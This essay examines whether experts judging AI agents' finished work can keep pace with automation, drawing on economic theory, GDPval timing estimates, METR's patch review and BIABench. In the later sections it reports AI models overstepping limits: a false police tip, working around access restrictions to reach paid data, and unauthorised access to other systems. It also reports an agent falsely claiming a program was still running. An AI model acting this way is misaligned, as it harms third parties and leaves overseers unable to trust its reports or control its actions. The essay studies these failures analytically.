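# Can human checking of AI work keep up with automation? Experts as judges of results, in software and other fields

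## The argument that people who can judge results will keep a role

Human checking of AI work means having a person decide whether something an AI system produced, such as a piece of software, a tax return, a contract or the reading of a scan, is fit to use. When AI systems mostly answered questions, checking took little extra work, because the person who asked also read the answer. By late 2026, the systems carry out whole pieces of work, often several at once, and the person who ordered the work may not have seen any of it being done. Many people draw the reassuring conclusion that machines will do the work and people who know the field will keep a job judging whether it was done right.

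The systems that do such work are agents, which are programs built around a language model. An agent takes a goal in ordinary words, then chooses and carries out the steps toward it, using the files, websites and software an office worker would use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, research a subject and draft a summary, analyse scientific data, and build a website and then test it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, takes an average of about ten actions per instruction (opening files, changing code, running commands), and more than a hundred for some instructions.

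Agents do not always succeed. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents working without human help finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The research group Epoch AI gave agents some of its staff's routine jobs, such as graphic design and planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the two leading models at 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A firm that uses agents therefore gets both good and bad work, and somebody has to tell the two apart.

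In an example from Anthropic's economists, an accountant who has never used Python asks an agent for a Python script to reconcile a company's books. The accountant states exactly which rules the script must enforce, and catches the odd case that it mishandles at the end of the month. This accountant is a *domain expert*, a person with working knowledge of the task's field, whether or not they can program. An *outcome judgement* means deciding from the reconciled books alone whether the agent did what was intended. A *process check* means reading the script line by line, or going through the agent's sources or its log of actions. The *ground truth* is the fact that finally settles whether the result was right. Here it is the money that really was in the accounts, which may come to light only at the next audit, so a judgement made before then is in effect a forecast of it.

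### The argument and its seven premises

The strongest version of the argument assumes that agents become better than any person at every step of a task. They would still serve someone else's purpose, which no instruction can fully describe. An accountant who tells an agent to "reconcile these two ledgers" wants books that the company can rely on, and the instruction leaves most of that out. The person whose purpose it is can see that a result misses it, perhaps with no idea how to do better. People have long judged work they could not do themselves. A house buyer who cannot lay a brick can still see that there is no room for the piano, and hires a surveyor to check the parts that need a trained eye. If agents make work cheap, people will order far more of it, and someone will have to accept or refuse each result. On this view, automation creates the demand for judges, and better models do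 not reduce it.

For that conclusion to follow, seven things have to be true.

1. **The result shows whether the aim was met.** An expert can tell from the finished work, without a process check, whether it does what was wanted. This fails wherever good and bad work look alike on the day of delivery.
2. **Judging costs less than doing.** If reviewing a contract takes a lawyer as long as drafting it, the agent has saved nobody any time.
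3. **Knowing the field equips a person to judge.** The accountant need not be able to write the script, and years of bookkeeping are the right preparation for accepting or refusing what it produces.
4. **Careful judges catch the errors that matter.** They may miss slips of no consequence. They have to find the harmful mistakes, even in polished work from a system that was right the last fifty times.
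5. **This holds outside software.** A programmer can run a program and watch it fail. A lawyer cannot run a contract.
6. **AI cannot take over the judging.** Otherwise the same progress that automated the work goes on to automate its acceptance.
7. **Checking capacity can grow with volume.** Checking capacity is the amount of work that the available experts can properly judge in a given time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Had its staff done nothing all day but judge, they would have had a little over two and a half hours for each eight hours of agent running time.

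The consequences differ depending on which premise fails. If experts can't see faults in the result, they can check the process instead and keep their role, but this costs more, perhaps more than anyone will pay. If checking capacity falls behind the volume of work, experts keep their jobs but most of the work goes out unchecked. If AI learns to judge results well, checking may improve but no longer involve people.

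### Who holds which version

Three economists at the University of Toronto worked out a theory of why cheap machine output could make human judgement more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. In their set-up a decision maker chooses an action *x* from a set *X*. The payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) depends on *θ*, a state of the world that nobody knows for certain. A prediction *s* sharpens the odds on *θ*, and the decision maker solves

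$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

where *F*(*θ* | *s*) is the probability distribution of the state once the prediction is in. Textbooks usually take the payoff function *u* as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that somebody has to work out, at a cost in time and effort, what each action would be worth in each state, and this work is what they mean by judgement. A bank can buy a better estimate of whether a card payment is fraudulent. It still has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer, and how bad to let a thief through. In the model, prediction and judgement are complements (more of one raises the value of the other) as long as judging is not too difficult. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, Agrawal gave the short version: "the value of human judgment goes up".

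This supports the case for human checkers less than it seems to. Judgement in the model means knowing what outcomes are worth, which a person can settle before any work begins, while outcome judgement comes afterwards. The two overlap, since nobody can accept or refuse a result without knowing what was wanted, but a firm might write down its payoffs once and leave the inspection to a machine. The paper also assumes from the start that only humans can judge (premise 6), on the ground that an AI of the time could not infer people's preferences outside simple closed settings.

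Two other papers by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb narrow the claim further. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) showed that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgement and lowers the returns to others, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) separated "opportunity judgment", the ability to see where a process could start or improve, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgement always complements tools of this kind, but payoff judgement may not. Checking a result seems to draw on both, because seeing that a draft could be better takes opportunity judgement, while deciding whether to accept it as it stands looks more like payoff judgement. The theorem therefore leaves open whether checkers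 gain.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu object that agents increasingly take on the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. They argue that the human capacity to verify stays scarce, because in their model the cost of automating a task falls fast while human time and slow feedback keep up the cost of verifying it. They see three roles left for people: verifying and underwriting results, which means bearing the liability for errors; settling conflicts of value that no stated objective captures; and working where past data give no guide. Firms would come to resemble a sandwich, with human intent on top, machine execution in the middle and human underwriting at the bottom. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini said that people will draw their value from "our ability to steer and stand behind what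 is created".

The paper is more pessimistic than that remark. It describes the bottom of the sandwich as a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans", partly because experts produce the training data for their own replacements when they write down what they know so that firms can steer and test their agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. It challenges two of the premises at once, because the better an expert can explain how to judge a piece of work, the easier it becomes to teach a machine to do so.

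Anthropic's economists report from usage data that success with a coding agent depends more on knowing the field well than on being able to write code. That favours the domain expert over the programmer, though these users were directing the agent as well as judging its work.

Others see human checking as a temporary stage. The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses chess as his model. A computer beat the best human player in the 1990s. For some years afterwards, a good player working with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins on its own. In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) expects the same progression for questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, but would leave people to decide questions where values conflict, such as immigration policy. Judging results involves both kinds of question.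 Whether the ledgers balance is a question of fact, while whether the board should act on the report depends partly on what the board cares about.

In *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, a Scientific American opinion piece from the time of GPT-4, the marketing scholars Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar go further. They expect AI to replace every job eventually, with the "human feedback provider", who tells the machines what people want, the last to go. That job would end once a computer understands people completely. In *The Shifting Bottleneck*, published in a newsletter for managers, ashbhatia draws a similar conclusion from office practice, arguing that a person in the middle of a process is a bottleneck and that organisations remove bottlenecks. The writer leaves people two tasks, specifying the work and validating it, but says validation should not be delegated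 "just yet".

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look, because the claim that "people who can judge results will keep a role" may mean that checking will stay necessary, that humans will do it, or that it will employ many people. Checking could stay necessary but be done by AI, or by only a few people.

The least disputed part of the argument is that checking will stay necessary. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, writes that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to knowing that it is correct. Yet he advises programmers to have AI agents run the checks, such as tests that imitate real users or comparisons of an old and a new version of a system on randomly chosen inputs. A human "still owns what ships" but reviews the evidence from those checks as well as the code. This arrangement involves more checking than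 before, but people do less of it by hand.

Humans currently judge results at the leading laboratories. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November the company described humans as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). These reports describe conditions in 2026, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it too would work under human supervision.

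People give two reasons for expecting humans to keep a role in judging results. The first is that experts will judge better than machines. The second is that someone has to answer for the result, and ashbhatia concedes that for the most serious decisions, liability may have to rest with a person. This second reason could keep a human in place long after experts stop judging better than machines. But a person who signs for what an AI judge has examined needs legal standing more than knowledge of the field, so the need for accountability does little to support the argument that experts will keep a role because of their knowledge.

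Human judgement also may not stay with the people who exercise it now. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues replied that if a machine reads the scan, the remaining task is to weigh a biopsy against leaving the patient alone, and asked whether a radiologist is the best person to do that. It might instead be a physician involved later in the patient's care, or someone in a new job that merges radiology with pathology.

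The claim about how many people will keep a role is the hardest to derive from the seven premises, and the premise that judging is quick counts against it. Suppose a hundred people write reports, and judging a report takes a tenth of the time that writing it took. Once agents do the writing, ten people can judge everything the hundred used to produce, and demand for reports would have to grow tenfold to keep all hundred employed. The less time judging takes, the fewer judges a given volume of work requires. Tools that let each expert check more have the same effect.

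The economist Pascual Restrepo, whose model Catalini and colleagues set out to answer, expects total wages to stay at or above their old level while labour's share of national income falls toward zero. People would be left with work that growth does not depend on, and in his phrase "we won't be missed". Catalini and colleagues reply that people will be missed, because without them machines would produce more and more work that meets the measurements but not the intention behind them. Neither argument implies that large numbers of people will work as checkers.

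## What can and cannot be judged from the result alone

The case for human checkers assumes, first, that an expert can tell from finished work whether it does what the person who ordered it wanted. The *intended result* is the one that person would accept if they knew every relevant fact about the work, including facts that come out later. Nobody has all those facts at delivery, so checkers rely instead on something they can observe, whether the instruction, a test, or the customer's satisfaction.

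Work can follow the instruction, pass the tests and satisfy the customer without doing what was intended. The instruction leaves out most of the intention, as the accountant's order to reconcile two ledgers did. A passed test shows only that the work behaves properly in the cases the test's author thought of. Customers can be happy with work that is useless to them, as long as they can't tell. Catalini and colleagues call work that meets the measurements but not the intention "counterfeit utility".

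Sometimes there is no single intention to compare the work with. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals in real workplaces change during a project, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did a task well. An expert can't settle that kind of disagreement by examining the result more closely, because somebody first has to decide whose purpose the work should serve.

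### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied the same problem in consumer purchases. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can see before paying (a coat in a shop), from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use (a bottle of wine). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after use. Their typical example was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

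A driver can't tell from using a repaired car whether it needed the repair. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* explains that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had years left in them. A later problem also doesn't prove that the expert made a mistake. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was healthy when the dentist last checked it.

*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market whose customers lack the expertise to assess a service before or after they buy it, and shows that such a market has no fraud-free equilibrium. The model depends on sellers profiting from deceit, which an AI agent may not do. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that competition between suppliers will drive out bad work when buyers can't recognise it.

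AI work falls into all three classes. The layout of a brochure is a search good. A sales forecast is an experience good, because the company can check it once the quarter's figures come in. Advice that a company needs no licence for its new product may be a credence good, because the company never learns whether the advice was right unless a regulator asks. One document can belong to several classes. A reader sees immediately that the forecast's charts are legible, but has to wait three months to learn whether its numbers were accurate.

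Expertise helps people judge some credence goods but not others. A motorist lacks the skill to tell whether brake shoes needed replacing, but a second mechanic can tell if somebody kept the old ones. No expert can know today what a regulator will decide in three years. A domain expert can therefore judge results better than the customer in economists' accounts of these goods, but only where the obstacle is a lack of field knowledge and the evidence still exists.

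The *feedback delay* is the time between delivery and the moment the ground truth becomes known. It is close to zero for a search good and may never end for a credence good. Errors accumulate during this delay. Suppose an agent drafts twenty contracts every working day, all with the same flaw, and the first dispute comes after two years. By then, about ten thousand contracts contain the flaw. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to sell widely produced output that a person can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short bursts of code. Experience with those products is a poor guide to work with a long feedback delay.

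### A web page that loads

Anybody judging a web page would first check that it opens in the browser. The person who ordered it can then look at the layout, read the text and try using the page, for instance by sending a message through the contact form or opening the site on an old phone. Such trials still count as outcome judgement because they require no knowledge of how the agent built the page, but they cover only what somebody thinks to try. A page that stores customers' passwords without protection looks and behaves like a safe one until someone steals them.

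Programmers automate these trials by writing tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the tests miss using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and a program accepts it if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own verdicts, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, and others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

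The adjustment matters because maintainers' judgments are imperfect too. METR also showed the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may well be different for the systems of late 2026.

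One pattern in METR's results may also hold for later models. Maintainers approved a barely larger share of patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as their only fault. The newer model made fewer errors that tests could catch, but it still made errors that a person had to find.

Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. METR found the same fault in only one of the 27 problems it checked for it. OpenAI's rate may be higher because it audited only problems that models often failed.

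Whether reading code checks the result or the process depends on what the customer ordered. The accountant wanted reconciled books and received them, so the Python script was part of the process. METR's maintainers were judging a result, because a maintainer receives the code itself, which other programmers will have to read and change for years. The study therefore favours premise 1 in one respect, because people who knew the projects could find, from the delivered work alone, much that the tests had missed.

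### A spreadsheet with a plausible total

Suppose an agent builds a budget in which the formula for the yearly total leaves out December. The total comes out roughly a twelfth too low but looks reasonable. An accountant can still catch the mistake from the figures, by adding the column again or comparing the total with the bank's.

A different mistake gets past both of these checks. If the agent typed a tax rate of 20% into a formula instead of linking to the cell that holds the rate, every figure is right until the rate changes, and only someone who opens the formula will notice the mistake before then. A process check is the right way to catch this, at least if the company plans to reuse the spreadsheet.

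The best evidence against having experts inspect the process whenever a number might be wrong comes from microscopy. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 16 image-analysis tasks from published biological studies, such as counting cells or following bacteria through a film. An agent received the raw images and a biologist's request, and each run got two scores between 0 and 1. The outcome score compared the agent's files with the ground truth. The process score was the weighted share of items the run satisfied on an expert-written checklist of good practice, which covered matters such as the choice of method, quality control and documentation. An AI model filled in the checklist for every run. To test that model, a cell biologist went through 20 of the runs item by item without seeing its marks.

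The biologist's process scores did not help distinguish right results from wrong ones. Their correlation with the outcome scores was −0.03, which means there was almost no linear relation between the two. Five of the twenty runs failed almost completely, with outcome scores below 0.1, but the biologist scored their process between 0.74 and 0.82.

Twenty runs is a small sample, compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to +0.42, so the biologist's marks may contain some information about the outcome. But the AI model's process scores, which covered 282 runs, did little better. Their correlation with outcome was 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 when Pan and colleagues left out the runs that had scored close to zero. Taking longer was not a sign of quality either. Runs with an outcome below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for those that scored 0.5 or more.

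Three failed runs show how good practice and wrong results go together:

- One agent had to count bright spots in cell nuclei. It reported that it had measured 1,609 nuclei, but the table it delivered held 266, and the reference held 2,062. It also reversed the biological finding, giving more spots to a mutant protein than to the normal one. Process score: 0.71.
- Another agent used a standard method for the same task and found 1.2 spots per nucleus for the normal protein, where the reference has 36. It had set its detection thresholds once and never compared them with the images. Process score: 0.87.
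- An agent with a different task wrote a complete analysis program, announced that the program was still running and would deliver the files by itself, and stopped. Nothing was running. Process score: 0.80.

Two of these errors could have been caught from the results without ground truth. Anyone who counted the rows in the first agent's table would have noticed the mismatch between 266 and 1,609, and anyone who looked for the third agent's file would have found nothing there. Pan and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about outcome judgement when they say that comparison with the reference catches each error and that a reading of the run would miss them. The first agent had also saved 27 pictures with its outlines drawn over the images, which would have shown that it was merging neighbouring nuclei, but it never looked at them. The error by a factor of thirty is harder to catch, because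 a biologist would have to open the images and see that the agent had thrown out the dense clusters of spots.

An expert without ground truth can also rerun the agent on the same task. When Pan and colleagues repeated identical runs, the scores differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent-task pairs. If two runs produce very different counts, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an agent can make the same mistake twice.

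### A contract clause that matters only in a dispute

A clause that limits one side's liability has no effect until the two sides have a dispute. If one contract in a hundred ends in a dispute, ninety-nine bad clauses in a hundred go unnoticed, and those clients are as satisfied as they would be with good ones. A firm that judged its agent's drafting by the number of complaints would learn almost nothing for years.

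A lawyer can assess a clause on the day it is delivered, because the full text is there to read. The lawyer compares it with what the client wants and with how courts have treated similar wording. The assessment is still a forecast of how the clause will work, though probably a good one if the clause is familiar. The firm can also get feedback sooner by asking a second lawyer to attack the clause as the other side would.

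Even a well-worded clause can have faults that don't show in its text. The agent may have relied on a statute that has since changed, or drafted the clause without knowing that it contradicts another of the client's contracts. The agent's list of sources can help the lawyer find such faults, and the lawyer can look up one statute without retracing the rest of the work.

### An agent that finishes its task and does harm elsewhere

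On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The model was running a test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a police page about the murder, with a form for tips from the public. The model's tip claimed that its author had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description.

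Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model did well by the letter of its instructions, since it thought of a task that suited the page and completed it. Anyone who has reported a crime knows why it should not have sent the tip, and this was not in the instructions. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of its models' failures, but adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026).

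An expert who judged only the completed task would have had no reason to look for the harm, because it was in somebody else's records. The police gave no warning either, because the site had marked the tip as spam and it never reached them. They learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic told them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

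Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Some of the other cases are a bigger problem for judging work by its results. In one group, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Data that an agent took without permission look the same as data that somebody paid for, so an expert could approve a flawless analysis that the company has no right to use. Anthropic classed most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete the task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this delivers more finished work than one that stops and admits failure, so it looks like the better agent to someone who sees only the results.

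### When a process check adds information and when it misleads

A process check says something about a result only if right and wrong results fare differently under it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

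Suppose half of an agent's results are right, and 90% of those pass the check. If 85% of the wrong ones pass too, a pass raises the chance that a result is right from 50% to about 51%. If only 10% of the wrong ones pass, a pass raises it to 90%.

The BIABench checklist looks much more like the 85% case. It gave credit for scale bars, figure legends and well-documented code, all of which a tidy but mistaken analysis can have. The biologist found failures on 44% of the minor items and only 4% of the critical ones. One item, whether the agent had set its parameters by looking at the images, did bear directly on the thirtyfold error. Of the 19 runs the biologist could judge on that item, 13 failed, but each run had about sixty items, so a single failure barely changed the score. A checker who relies on such a score is worse off than one who knows that nobody has checked, because the score makes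 the checker confident without evidence.

Giving the models a good process in advance did not help much either. Pan and colleagues gave two models an expert's detailed protocol in place of the biologist's short request, and the average outcome score rose by 0.01 or less. Scores on individual tasks changed a lot, in both directions. With one of the models, the score for tracking bacteria rose from 0.32 to 0.94, while the score for counting cells fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

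These cases support a narrow process check, aimed at a step that could have spoiled the result without leaving a visible trace in it. Examples are checking whether the lawyer's agent used the current statute and whether the tax rate is written into the formula. Where an expert can observe the outcome directly, that is better than checking the process. A biologist would learn more about the spot count from an hour with the microscope images than from an hour with the agent's log.

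When an AI causes harm outside the work it delivers, the log may be the only place where the harm shows. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company identified in August and which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. At that volume, people can decide what the search should look for and read the few cases it finds, but they can't read all the transcripts themselves.

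## Whether judging a result costs less than producing it

The second premise, that judging a result takes less work than producing it, clearly holds for a poster. A shop owner can spot the wrong opening hours in seconds, while designing the poster takes an afternoon. But a reviewer may have to rebuild much of the reasoning behind a financial model before approving it. Some of the agent's work will also be unusable, and the expert will then have to do the job after already spending time judging it.

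### How GDPval timed the doing and the judging

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured how long it takes to produce a result and how long it takes to judge one, across a wide range of office work. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems do professional tasks. It covers 44 occupations, all done mostly on a computer, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished product. In one task, shown in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the sound technician of a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage, showing the position of every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, for venues to use before the band arrives.

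For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained their ranking. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its products.

Doing one of these tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, according to the people who wrote the tasks and the reviewers who checked their estimates. Judging one took 109 minutes, about 27% as long. The researchers measured judging time with software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it.

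Both numbers are rough. The graders had to read a stranger's request, compare at least two products and write down their reasons. Someone who had ordered the work would already know the request and might be quicker. But the graders could also compare the work with a professional's version, which real reviewers usually don't have and which makes it easier to notice what is missing. The paper also gives a longer average for doing the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours, and by that figure judging would take only 19% as long as doing.

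### Try the AI once, then do it yourself

Patwardhan and colleagues then asked how much time an expert would save by letting a model try each task once, judging the result, and doing the task from scratch if the result was not good enough. The expected time per task is

$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where

- *M* is the time the model takes to produce its result,
- *R* is the *review time*, which the expert spends judging that result,
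- *w* is the *win rate*, the share of results that graders prefer to the human professional's,
- *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task without AI.

The expert spends *R* whether the result is good or bad. The last term accounts for failures, the share 1 − *w* of cases in which the expert also has to do the whole task.

GPT-5, the best OpenAI model in the 2025 paper, had a win rate of 39.0% and took about four and a half minutes per task. With 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance that the expert had to spend 404 minutes redoing the task, the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This made the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert needed about 464 minutes and was slower than without AI, at 0.87 times the speed. If review and rework are left out, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person.

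The model's own speed hardly matters here. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the gain would have risen from 1.12 to 1.14. Leaving *M* out, the expert breaks even when *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* equals *H*, so that

$$w = \frac{R}{H} = \frac{109}{404} \approx 27\%$$

If fewer than 27% of an agent's results are good enough, reviewing them takes the expert more time than it saves. In money, the break-even point is about 24%, because in the paper a task costs $361 on average and a review costs $86.

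The paper defines *w* as the share of results that graders rated better than the human's, which would exclude ties. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5 38.8% for "wins or ties", nearly the same as the 39.0% in the paper's calculation, so the paper probably counts ties as successes. That seems reasonable, since a result as good as a professional's needs no rework.

### Full review caps the gain at about 3.7 times

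Even if the agent is never wrong, an expert who reviews everything spends 109 minutes on each task, compared with 404 minutes to do it without the agent. The speedup can't exceed 404/109, or about 3.7 times.

Models have moved through much of that range since the paper came out. GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Ties make up a noticeable part of such scores. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, of which 70.8 points were outright wins, according to The Decoder.

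Scores for later models are harder to put into the formula because they compare the models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) lists Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 254 points over GPT-5.5 means that judges should prefer its work about 81% of the time. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets another AI model at 1,600. These ratings suggest that *w* has risen further since April, but they don't measure how often a professional would still have done better.

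The table applies the formula to these win rates, using the review and working times from 2025. Only the rows for GPT-4o and GPT-5 include the model's own time.

| Share of results that are good enough | Expected minutes per task | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 | 0.87 |
| 27% (break-even) | 404 | 1.0 |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 227 | 1.8 |
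| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 170 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 149 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 109 | 3.7 |

At a win rate of 90%, the expert spends 109 minutes judging and an average of 40 minutes redoing failures, so quicker review would help more than better results. Halving the review time would raise the gain from 2.7 to 4.3 times, while eliminating all failures would raise it only to 3.7 times.

If an agent succeeded 90% of the time and demand did not grow, 37 people could deliver the work that a hundred used to do. Of the 37, 27 would judge results and ten would redo the failures.

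Asking the agent to try again doesn't raise the maximum possible gain. If the expert requests a new version after every refusal and never does the task themselves, the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. With GPT-5, the expert would be 1.39 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.12 times for a single try. With GPT-4o, the expert would be less than half as fast as without AI. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent that can't do a task will fail every time, and the expert will spend time reviewing each attempt.

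### What the formula leaves out

The win rate is a strict standard for some purposes, because a result can lose to a professional's work and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 results that had lost, who rated roughly 29% of them bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the result was acceptable but the human's was better. If an expert had redone only the bad and catastrophic results, that would have been about 18% of GPT-5's work, and the gain would have been about 2.2 times instead of 1.12.

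Other employers ask for more than GDPval's graders did. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If no result met an expert's standard, *w* would be zero, and with GDPval's times the expert would work only 0.79 times as fast as without AI. The same model can therefore save one firm more than half its time and slow another down, depending on what each accepts.

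Some of the formula's other simplifications also make AI look worse than it is. An expert who finds a fault can often correct it in minutes and keep the rest of the work. Experts also learn to write better instructions, and they review faster once they know the type of task and the model's usual mistakes. Human work needs review too. If a supervisor would have spent the same 109 minutes reviewing a colleague's version, the human baseline is 513 minutes instead of 404, and the ceiling rises to 4.7 times.

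The formula may also be too generous, because it leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests gave the models all the context they needed. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an office, somebody has to spend time supplying that context.

Win rates were also highest for tasks that take a person less than two hours, and declined steadily as tasks got longer. The published calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average working time, so it underestimates the time spent redoing failed tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, which gives the same average of 404. An agent that succeeds at every short task and fails at every long one has a success rate of 50%. The averages give 311 minutes of expert time per task, but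 the true figure is 463, because every task the expert has to redo is a long one. Without AI, the expert would need only 404 minutes per task.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right, but GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A reviewer who wrongly rejects good work spends another 404 minutes redoing it. Wrongly accepting bad work makes the reviewer look faster, since nobody redoes it, but it causes problems later, often for somebody else.

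If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer misses one failure in five, 2% of results go out with a fault. The expert saves about 263 minutes on every task, so the saved time outweighs the harm as long as a missed fault does harm equivalent to less than about 220 hours of work on average. A clumsy brochure will never do that much harm, but a wrong diagnosis or a faulty liability clause easily could. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's failures judged about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included dangerous advice and recommending fraud.

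### What happened in workplaces

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time spent on making AI output trustworthy a "verification tax". In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey contrasts AI with earlier office technology. A source found online was the same as the one in the library, and spreadsheets did arithmetic reliably. AI drafts can be plausible but wrong, so people spend some, and sometimes all, of the time they save on checking the claims.

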